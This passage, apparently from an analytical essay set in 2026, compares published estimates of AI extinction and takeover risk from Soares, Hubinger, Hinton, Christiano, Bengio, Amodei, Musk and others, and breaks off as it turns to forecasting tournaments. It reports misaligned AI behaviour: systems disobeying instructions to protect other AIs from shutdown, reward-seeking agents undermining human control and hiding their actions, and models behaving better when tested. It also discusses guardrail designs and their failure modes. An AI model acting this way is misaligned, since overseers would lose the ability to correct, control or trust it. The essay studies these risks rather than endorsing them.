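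Soares came closest to giving a date on New Zealand radio at the end of October 2025. According to the programme summary for RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he called it a good bet that a child born that day was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. Children finish school at about 18, so this implies a roughly 50% or higher chance of such a death by about 2043.

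In November 2025, Soares told a conference in Washington that expert estimates as high as 25% for the odds of destruction were "wildly optimistic", according to Briefly's *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?* This implies that his own figure was well above 25%, though he again gave no time period.

### What had changed by October 2026

| Date | Soares's estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
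|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 95% (implied) | Safeguards on advanced AI are inadequate | None stated | Advanced AI exists |
| 2021 | 77%, "a bit too low" | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | None |
| 2021 | 90% (implied) | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Powerful planning AI becomes possible and affordable by then |
| July 2022 | Over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI | "Our lifetimes" | None |
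| August 2025 | At least 95% | Extinction | None stated | Current trends continue |
| October 2025 | Roughly 50% or more (implied) | A child born then dies from something AI does | About 18 years | None stated |
| November 2025 | Well above 25% (implied) | Destruction of humanity | None stated | None stated |
| October 2026 | More than 50% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |

The estimates conditional on powerful AI, or on no change of course, have stayed between 90% and 95% since 2014, apart from a more hopeful period after Puerto Rico. They had little room to rise. Soares has, if anything, become less pessimistic about whether people might stop AI development. In 2021 he called civilisation "categorically incapable" of organising the huge effort needed to gain more time. By 2026 he was telling Thompson that extinction was not inevitable and that a public AI incident had given him hope.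 Growing pessimism about misaligned AI, or about governments, is therefore a poor explanation for the October figure.

Shorter timelines explain it better. The 77% risk by 2070, spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, is about 3% a year, or 26% over a decade. The 90% from 2022, spread evenly over 50 years, is 37% a decade. Soares never said that the risk was even, and he may always have expected most of it to come early. But if he did not, he must have come to expect much of it sooner to reach more than 50% in ten years.

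Soares said in 2021 that truly good AI programming would come just before AGI. In September 2026 he co-wrote an anniversary review of the book, which cited AI agents that could automate programming tasks lasting hours. It is debatable whether those agents are truly good at programming, but by his own reasoning they should have brought his expected date for AGI closer.

Some of the rise can be explained without a change of mind, because a ten-year period ends later when the estimate is made later. The median view in MIRI's 2023 poll was that AGI would arrive in 2032, about one year before the end of the ten years following the poll. The ten years following October 2026 end about four years after 2032, which leaves more time for AI to improve further and for everyone to die. Someone who still expected AGI in 2032 would therefore have a higher ten-year estimate in 2026 than in 2023.

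The comparison with the radio interview is limited evidence that Soares's view changed, because both statements give only a minimum probability. Within twelve months, the period shrank from about 18 years to ten, and the end date moved from about 2043 to 2036. But someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 55% must put extinction by 2043 at 55% or more, so Soares could have believed both statements at the same time.

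Thompson's question also matters because it supplied a threshold and a deadline, which Soares had avoided giving. He answered with the kind of single number that his website criticises. He might well have given the same answer if someone had pressed him in the same way in 2025. Most likely, his expected date had moved closer since 2021 and Thompson got him to say so. It is impossible to tell how much of that change happened in the final year, because he had given no ten-year figure before.

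### The retirement account

Soares said he had not contributed to his 401(k) for a decade, which dates that decision to about 2016, but it may go back further. A 401(k) is an American retirement account that an employer runs and workers pay into from their wages. His was through Google, which Gioino notes he left in 2014, so he could not have kept contributing after that, whatever he thought about AI. His statement that he does not save for retirement at all is better evidence of his views on AI.

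That choice fits what he was saying at the time, as he had recently put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5%. He could lose a good deal by it if he is wrong, so it is reasonable evidence that he means what he says. It doesn't show whether he became more worried in 2026.

Soares's decision to stop saving is also poor evidence that he expected a catastrophe within ten years. Someone who stops saving in his twenties or thirties need only expect a catastrophe before his sixties, which is closer to the "our lifetimes" of Soares's 2022 post. If he had stopped in 2016 because he expected everyone to be dead within ten years, he would already have been wrong by the time Thompson asked him.

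## Other researchers' estimates for the next ten years

Most public estimates of AI extinction risk cover a longer period than Soares's or don't specify one. The closest comparisons come from a few AI safety researchers who gave figures in 2026 for the next ten years or less. They accept much of his argument, but everyone who gave a ten-year figure gave a lower estimate than his.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

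These numbers reached a wide public because a researcher resigned. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he did not call their safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure it was under. According to Coxon, Anthropic understands the danger and races anyway because it believes that nobody else would act responsibly.

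Coxon gave no probability, but wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, implies a later date, about 2036. The ten-year period came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and gave his own estimate in a reply to Coxon.

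According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or marketing meant to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. The suspicion of marketing doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

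Coxon also said that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If they are right, public estimates from inside the companies are probably lower than what staff believe. But both men were describing their own colleagues, and nobody has published the private figures.

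| Person | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | Probably ten years | None stated | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated | One in three |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None stated | About 35% |
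| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
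| Nate Soares | October 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | More than 50% |

### Estimates of extinction

Hubinger's estimate is the most comparable to Soares's, because both cover the same event and period and neither man stated a condition. After agreeing with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His probability is probably lower than Soares's, although both men gave only a minimum and could hold the same belief. Soares's 50% threshold came from the question he was answering, but Hubinger chose his own, and someone who thought extinction more likely than not would be unlikely to choose 10%.

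He considers the risk from existing models low. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that he worries future systems could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would kill people.

Axios suggested that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, although nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The reason for choosing 10% matters less than this implies, since someone who chooses it because they are very unsure is still estimating a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

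Within two days, Hinton told the BBC that the 10% figure was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented this remark as backing for the warning from Anthropic, so Hinton was probably thinking of the same ten years. But he was accepting someone else's number, which is a weaker commitment than offering his own.

Hinton's earlier figures are hard to compare with his 10% for a single decade. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cites his estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. Spread evenly, that is roughly 3% to 7% per decade, so the 10% looks like a rise. But he has also used the same range for the chance of AI taking over, rather than extinction. He said of takeover that he happened to agree with Elon Musk on 10 to 20%, as TechSpot reported, and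 he called the number a wild guess.

In 2024 Hinton said he personally put the existential risk above 50%, but quoted 10 to 20% to take account of people he knew who thought it smaller. His own judgement of the argument may therefore have been close to Soares's. The lower figure allows for the chance that he was wrong.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the highest of the three extinction estimates. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October 2026, he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) adds that he described this as an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, not on a formal model.

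Five weeks earlier, in an essay for *The Guardian*, Turner had also given a one-in-three chance, but of an AI takeover and with no time limit. Both figures can be exact only if he thinks nearly every takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone in that time. More likely, "one in three" is his rough figure for things going terribly wrong, and he did not adjust it when the wording changed. It may therefore not be a considered estimate of extinction in particular.

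### Estimates of takeover

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Another forum user asked him for his unconditional probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He instead gave his probability of AI takeover, "like 35%", and said takeover was the main reason he expected enormous numbers of deaths in that time.

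Shlegeris also said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover, and Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction in that case at only about 25%. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about 9%. The ten-year figure on these assumptions would be lower still, because Greenblatt allows 300 years after the takeover for the last person to die. Shlegeris's 35% is close to Turner's one in three, but it implies a chance of extinction by this route roughly a quarter as large.

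Paul Christiano also talks mainly about loss of control. He founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, he announced that he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a note at the end, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these numbers convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that produces stable estimates.

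By November his figures were higher. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that in his Hinton Lecture in Toronto, the first in a series, he described the past three to six months as "extremely alarming" and roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened.

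If Christiano uses "takeover" to mean irreversible loss of control, his one-year estimate more than doubled in two months. Recent events can explain only part of the increase, because much of the period that alarmed him came before his September statement. He may also have been more cautious in writing than in speech. LessWrong users discussing the statement thought that becoming a director had softened its tone, although one of them still found it stark compared with his earlier writing.

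Christiano gave two other estimates in November that are easy to confuse with that 10%. He gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. This includes disasters short of a takeover, so it should be the larger number. He also put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period for this estimate as three years and describes the condition as AI companies failing to take proactive steps.

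Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted the remark with its condition but left the condition out of his opening sentence, which said the odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" were perhaps a coin toss at best. He also reported that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death within months. But Christiano told the audience that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. His claim covers deaths at any time, not just in the coming months, and could be true at a probability below 50% if no other single cause were more likely.

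The coin flip is hard to reconcile with his September estimate of 15% over three years. If 15% were still his overall estimate, he could give at most a 30% chance to the companies failing to act, because 0.3 × 0.5 is already 15%. He would then have to think they were at least 70% likely to take the steps he wants, but he had just written that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His overall three-year estimate has probably risen along with his one-year estimate. He gave no ten-year estimate, but it would have to be at least as high as his three-year one.

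Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of "AI 2027", is often credited with a p(doom) of 70%. That appears to exceed Soares's minimum, but it is not an estimate of extinction within ten years, so it would be a mistake to cite it as agreement with Soares. The figure comes from a June 2024 article by Kevin Roose in *The New York Times*, which gave it as the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Catastrophic harm can leave billions of survivors, and the article gave no deadline. Kokotajlo did think at the time that there was an even chance of AGI by 2027, so he presumably expected much of the danger to come early.

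### What keeps them below 50%

Moderate doubts about several steps of Soares's argument are enough to produce an estimate well below his, even without rejecting any single step. These researchers' explanations show which steps they doubt.

Christiano is the clearest case because he agrees with Soares about so much. He thinks AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. He thinks that within six months this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and that the result would be superintelligence. If people build it "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and Soares would agree, though he would put it more strongly.

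Christiano thinks full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. That helps explain his low estimate for the next year, but it does little to lower the risk over ten. His ten-year estimate depends more on the condition "without more robust alignment". He believes companies could do a lot to reduce the risk on their own by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk, though he thinks reducing it to an acceptable level would also take coordination between countries. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

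Wilkins finds this position incoherent, and asks why people who believe it don't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. But the gap between Christiano's conditional and unconditional figures shows that he thinks companies' conduct greatly affects the risk, so a seat on a safety committee makes sense if the committee can actually restrain the company. The committee has the formal authority to halt the release of a model, but several LessWrong commenters doubted whether that would matter in practice. One pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it internally, before any release.

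The problem Christiano sees in AI systems may also be easier to fix than the one Soares sees. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and Christiano worries that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. Greenberg put a similar explanation to Soares in 2025, in which the AI pursues the approval its developers rewarded. If reward-seeking is the main problem, changing what developers reward could help. Soares thinks the more pressing problem is that training leaves AIs with stray drives no matter what developers reward.

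Turner also thinks the outcome depends largely on human choices. "It depends on what we do next," he said of his one-in-three estimate. He wants the leading companies to slow their largest training runs so that researchers have more time for safety work, while smaller laboratories and businesses carry on. Soares would stop all training of general-purpose AI. The proposals reflect different beliefs about how hard alignment is. A slowdown makes sense if a few more years would let researchers solve it, but Soares argues that they are nowhere near a solution.

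Hubinger's wording also leaves room for success. A company trying to build superintelligence is in a bad position if it has no plan yet and is not clearly on track, but that doesn't mean he expects it to fail. He has stayed at Anthropic and believes it is "trying its best". Soares, by contrast, has called building superintelligence soon with modern methods a death sentence.

Shlegeris's estimate is lower than Soares's mainly because of the final step, from takeover to extinction. Even if he raised his probability of takeover from 35% to 90%, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would keep the chance of extinction by that route below 23%. To reach Soares's figure, he would have to change his mind about what an AI in control would do with people, not just about the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of alignment. Christiano is less specific. He wrote only that "most people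 could die" after a permanent loss of control, which leaves room for some surviving.

Hinton's 2024 remark suggests another reason for a lower estimate, unrelated to any step of the argument. A person may find the argument for catastrophe convincing and still lower their estimate because well-informed colleagues are not convinced. This is sensible if the colleagues reached their views independently and know things the person doesn't, but much less so if they are repeating one another or have a stake in the answer. Soares makes little allowance for such disagreement. In November 2025 he dismissed expert estimates as high as 25% as "wildly optimistic", whereas Hinton would have treated them as a reason to doubt himself.

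## The estimates of Bengio, Amodei and Musk

Three of the most quoted estimates of AI risk come from Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, and Musk runs a rival developer, xAI. Their figures lie between 10% and 25%, and none has a clear time frame.

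| Person | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic", including through human misuse | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | Collapse of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, according to Ted Cruz | Reported in September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 10–20% |

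These figures are vague, but they can still be compared with Soares's. Extinction within ten years is a narrower event than the ones the three men described, so each man's figure is an upper limit on his estimate for it. All three were therefore well below Soares when they gave their numbers, and differences in wording don't explain the gap.

### Bengio's 20%

Bengio told an Australian radio programme in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). He based this on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then attack humanity on a large scale, and a "maybe 50 per cent" chance of holding off such attacks.

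If he multiplied only those inputs, the second would have to be about 80%, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The decade applies only to the first input, so the 20% might include catastrophes that come well after 2033, provided that human-level AI arrives before then.

Bengio differs most from Soares on the last input, humanity's chance of defending itself. Bengio thought the chance was even, while Soares compares humanity to an amateur playing Magnus Carlsen. Bengio reasoned that people could not beat a hostile AI by their usual means, but might do it with the help of other AI that was at least as strong. An amateur can likewise beat Carlsen with a good chess program, but the amateur has to be able to trust the program, and Soares doubts that anyone can build a trustworthy AI of that strength in time.

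Bengio gives no current figure. The 20% is more than three years old, although If Anyone Builds It, the website for Soares's book, still quotes it. Two recent headlines could be mistaken for newer estimates. In May 2026 *Fortune* reran Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (2026), first published in October 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The headline, the same both times, ends "within 10 years". In the article Bengio predicts that major risks from AI could start to appear in five to ten years and advises people to prepare in case they come sooner, but he gives no probability of extinction in that time. TNW's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* also has "within a decade" in its headline, but "could" gives no indication of how likely that is.

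### Why Bengio rejects even a 1% risk

Bengio now talks less about how large the risk is than about how much risk people should accept. In the *Fortune* article, he said extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". In 2023 he had used a lower threshold, saying that a 0.1% chance of doom would be enough to make him spend the rest of his life trying to prevent it. Both numbers are levels at which he thinks people should act, not estimates of the risk, and he has never said that the real risk is that low.

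This argument is strong because it holds even if the probability is very uncertain. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, so a 1% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as the certainty of a disaster on the scale of the Second World War, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Someone who can't decide between 5% and 50% can still conclude that the danger deserves a major effort.

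The rule is less helpful for deciding what that effort should be. If a halt to AI development carried a 1% risk of some other catastrophe, such as a war over enforcing it, the rule would forbid both the halt and the race. Bengio draws a modest conclusion from the rule, telling the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that researchers should explore every promising technical approach and that the political problems need work too.

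In the same interview he said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current approaches will fail. He doesn't share Soares's near-certainty, but his argument against the race requires only a small chance of disaster. The outcomes he considers unacceptable go beyond extinction and include the destruction of democracies. In *AI* (2026), a June interview with the Italian broadcaster Rai, he said he worried most about AI in the hands of increasingly powerful governments.

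### How Scientist AI would work

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that three years earlier Bengio had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. He credited the change to his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. He had become very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

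He thinks today's training creates such goals in two ways. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and Bengio believes it picks up human drives in the process, including the drive to stay alive. He cites experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how that would earn a model reward, but a person might do the same for a friend. Developers then train the model to produce answers that people approve of, which can teach it to seek approval in ways nobody intended. Companies try to patch the resulting faults, which Bengio calls a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing.

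His alternative, Scientist AI, starts with a "non-agentic" predictor, which has no goals and estimates what is true without acting. Developers would train it on much the same text as today's models, but they would label the statements first. They would label most statements as things somebody wrote, which leaves open whether they are true. They would label a much smaller set as true, including proved theorems, the outputs of computer programs and some scientific measurements.

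The system would then learn to find the facts that best explain everything in its data, including why people wrote what they did. If many people have written that the Earth is flat, for example, the system would estimate the probability that it is flat and compare that with other explanations, such as a shared false belief, which fits the rest of the data about the planet much better. An ordinary language model learns what a person would be likely to say, whereas Scientist AI could answer a question marked as factual with the probability that a statement is true and a measure of how far to trust that answer.

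Bengio bases his safety claim on the mathematics of the training objective, the score that training minimizes. The score is lowest when the system's probabilities match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one that starts with a preference for simple explanations and updates correctly on all the data. Such a reasoner doesn't want anything to happen, so its answers don't depend on its desires and it has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone.

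The predictor's first practical use would be as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that chance was too high. Later, Bengio wants to turn the predictor itself into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. That would answer the commercial objection that companies want AI that does things. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Bengio said companies were pouring money into agents because that was where they could "make the fast buck".

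Turning a predictor into an agent brings back some of the danger. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled that critics had worried about how easily someone could do this. Bengio acknowledges that neural networks always make mistakes, and that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Part of his answer is that the predictor would estimate its own reliability and reject questions it can't answer well. But that wouldn't catch mistakes the predictor makes with confidence.

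Soares's argument raises a deeper doubt about Scientist AI, which would still be a neural network that developers train and do not fully understand. He thinks that training leaves stray drives in a system whatever its developers reward. Bengio's mathematics describes the best possible result of training, which real training only approximates, so a very capable system might come close to the ideal predictor and still have goals of its own. Bengio thinks his method can rule this out well enough to provide real guarantees. If he is right, Soares's claim that AI systems acquire goals nobody chose would be true of present methods but not of all methods. The two would then disagree less than it first appears, because Soares's warnings are about AI built with techniques like today's.

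Bengio and Soares differ more on how soon a solution could be ready. Bengio says his approach is close enough to current designs that it won't take a decade, and he told *Fortune* that it could be ready in "a reasonable number of years". Soares thinks researchers are nowhere near a solution.

But Bengio is much more optimistic that a solution exists than that it will arrive in time. At the launch of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, weeks after the *Fortune* interview, Transformer asked him whether researchers would solve alignment before AI became capable enough to transform society (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). "I really don't know," he said. He was hopeful about politics, because he thinks it is in countries' rational interest to agree on rules, as they did for nuclear weapons. By 24 November his tone was darker, as in the CBS News headline *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI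 pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He can consistently believe that a safe design is possible and that companies are rushing to build something else. Neither remark gives a percentage, so nobody can tell whether his estimate today would be above or below 20%.

### Amodei's 25%

Amodei gave his best-known figure on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, and that he had given the 25% figure before.

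The two numbers add up to 100%, so his two phrases, taken literally, rule out a future that is merely disappointing, or good for some people and bad for others. More likely he was dividing possible futures roughly into good and bad, and giving the bad ones a 25% chance.

In June 2026, Amodei reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse", according to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. The figure came up just after Chang asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Civilizational collapse is more definite than things going badly, but it is not extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives ‘a 25% chance things go really, really badly’* had likewise taken the 2025 figure to mean a disaster that ends society.

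Either figure may also include dangers other than AI escaping control. Amodei also warns about what people and governments might do with AI. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million people all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thought a competent security official might call this the most serious national security threat in a century, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Such a country would be dangerous if it had hostile aims of its own or if it faithfully served a hostile government. Soares's argument covers only the first danger. If part of Amodei's 10–25% is for misuse, his estimate of the risk Soares describes is even lower.

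The same essay shows that his lower number has little to do with timing. He thought AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, at least as soon as Soares expects. Suppose he puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 90%. Even if his whole 25% came from superintelligence within that time, the chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists would be about 28% (0.25 ÷ 0.9). Soares would put that chance above 90%. So the two disagree mainly about what happens after someone builds superintelligence.

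They disagree despite sharing a premise. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers "grow" AI models more than they build them, and that the models are very unpredictable and difficult to control. Soares says almost the same thing, and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence by this method. Amodei concludes that somebody careful should grow the models. He treats the difficulty as an engineering problem that gets easier with effort. Recent models behave better, which gives his view some support, though Soares doesn't count this as evidence either way.

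### Why Amodei builds it anyway

Amodei puts the chance of disaster at up to 25%. His main reason for helping to build AI anyway is that it will exist whether or not Anthropic takes part. In his essay he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If he is right, Anthropic's participation determines whether the leading companies include a cautious one. To take invented numbers, if the risk were 25% with Anthropic and 30% without it, closing the company would make catastrophe more likely. The June summary attributes the same reasoning to him, saying he claims that Anthropic lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it.

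He told Chang that when trustworthy companies adopt a safety practice, the others look bad until they copy it, and that a company has more of this influence when it leads the market. He also pointed to money that Anthropic had given up by cutting off access to its models in China, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, and by withholding its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking ability.

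These decisions are evidence that he will make sacrifices for caution. They don't settle whether Anthropic makes the world safer overall, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without it. A strong new competitor gives every other company a reason to hurry, and Amodei told Chang that Claude was already speeding up Anthropic's development of models. Bengio, who has talked with leaders of the major laboratories, thinks their belief that they must stay at the frontier to do any good comes partly from "motivated cognition", the habit of avoiding thoughts that threaten one's self-image. He says he was guilty of it for years.

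Amodei's other reason is the benefit he expects from AI, a century's worth of medical and scientific progress. He told Chang that he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the dangers. In August 2026 he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises (Fortune 2026). A benefit that large would be a good reason to accept some risk of extinction if we could get it only by taking the risk now. It is a weaker reason if the same cures would arrive after a delay of ten or twenty years, although people who died in the meantime would miss them.

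By September Amodei was saying "We need to slow down" and calling the speed of progress a "warning sign" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also proposed outside evaluation of AI models. This brought him closer to Soares on policy, but in June he had said that he did not believe in shutting the technology down. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had complained in response to the January essay that Amodei presents himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and narrows the range of actions that people are willing to consider. The argument that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is much weaker if a halt is achievable, and statements by the head of a leading laboratory affect whether it is.

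### Musk's 10–20%

Musk's figure has stayed at 10–20%, but the outcome it refers to has changed. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance that "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In September 2026, the American senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10–20% chance of AI destroying humanity (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). Like Turner's one in three, the figure seems to be a general measure of worry.

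It is also unclear whether the estimate is Musk's own. According to the unofficial fan site muskwiki, he cited Hinton's figure of roughly 10–20% and added that this leaves about an 80% chance of things going well. Hinton has also cited Musk for the same range, so the two figures are closer to one estimate than to two independent ones.

Musk's remarks in 2026 give little reason to update the number. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September, he was asked about fears that AI would end humanity and joked that everyone is going to die one day anyway (Topçu, 2026, *Elon Musk'tan “yapay zeka” açıklaması*). In an interview with *Tablet* magazine, reported in the Russian press on 2 December, he said there is always some chance of humanity coming close to extinction through a natural disaster, a world war or AI (Ведомости, 2026, *Маск*). That remark includes no percentage and would be true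 at almost any level of risk.

The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* covers a 2026 interview at a Tesla factory in Texas, in which Musk guessed that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years. He thought the most likely result was an age of "amazing abundance", and gave a global nuclear war as an example of what could prevent it. Like Amodei, Musk expects superintelligence well within Soares's ten years. His lower estimate of extinction risk depends on his view that superintelligence will probably turn out well.

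His reason is a belief about what makes AI dangerous. According to muskwiki, he most fears an AI whose training leads it away from the truth, and he wants to prevent this by building one that seeks the truth and reasons from the laws of physics. The idea has some merit, because an AI with false beliefs could do great harm while trying to help, and one that had learned to say false things to please its makers would be hard to supervise. Bengio also wants to build AI around truthful answers.

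But Bengio's plan depends on the predictor having no goals, and Musk's remedy doesn't remove an AI's goals. An AI can understand the world perfectly and still have goals that are bad for people. Soares's example of chatbots that encourage delusions shows this on a small scale, because those chatbots could give the right answer when asked. A superintelligence that sought the truth above everything else might even use the world's resources to find more of it, with the kind of indifference to people that Soares expects to kill everyone.

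Musk's other proposal, which doesn't depend on that theory, was for companies to test each other's models. At the summit he suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies let their competitors test new models before release, so that no company is the only judge of its own models. He said they could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) that he had just endorsed Amodei's view of the risk, though not all of Amodei's plan for slowing down. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to announce them. But Bengio points out that the most advanced models can tell when they are being tested and behave better then, and a test before release would miss the dangers of training and internal use.

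Musk also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic at the summit for describing a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. The same criticism applies to Musk, who was raising billions of dollars for xAI when he gave his own 10–20% estimate in Riyadh. His reason for building AI despite the risk differs from Amodei's. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. That explains why someone might want to see superintelligence arrive, but it doesn't show that building it lowers the risk, and it offers nothing to the people who would share the risk without having chosen it.

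## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and expert surveys

Musk and Hinton have each cited the other for a risk of 10–20%, so two famous estimates can provide little more evidence than one. Tournaments and surveys reduce this problem by asking many people the same question at the same time, usually about a defined event with a deadline. The medians from the main tournaments and surveys are all well below Soares's figure, even among people whose job is to prevent human extinction.

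### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that works with Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The others were experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 who specialised in AI. Participants made their own forecasts, argued over them in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons.

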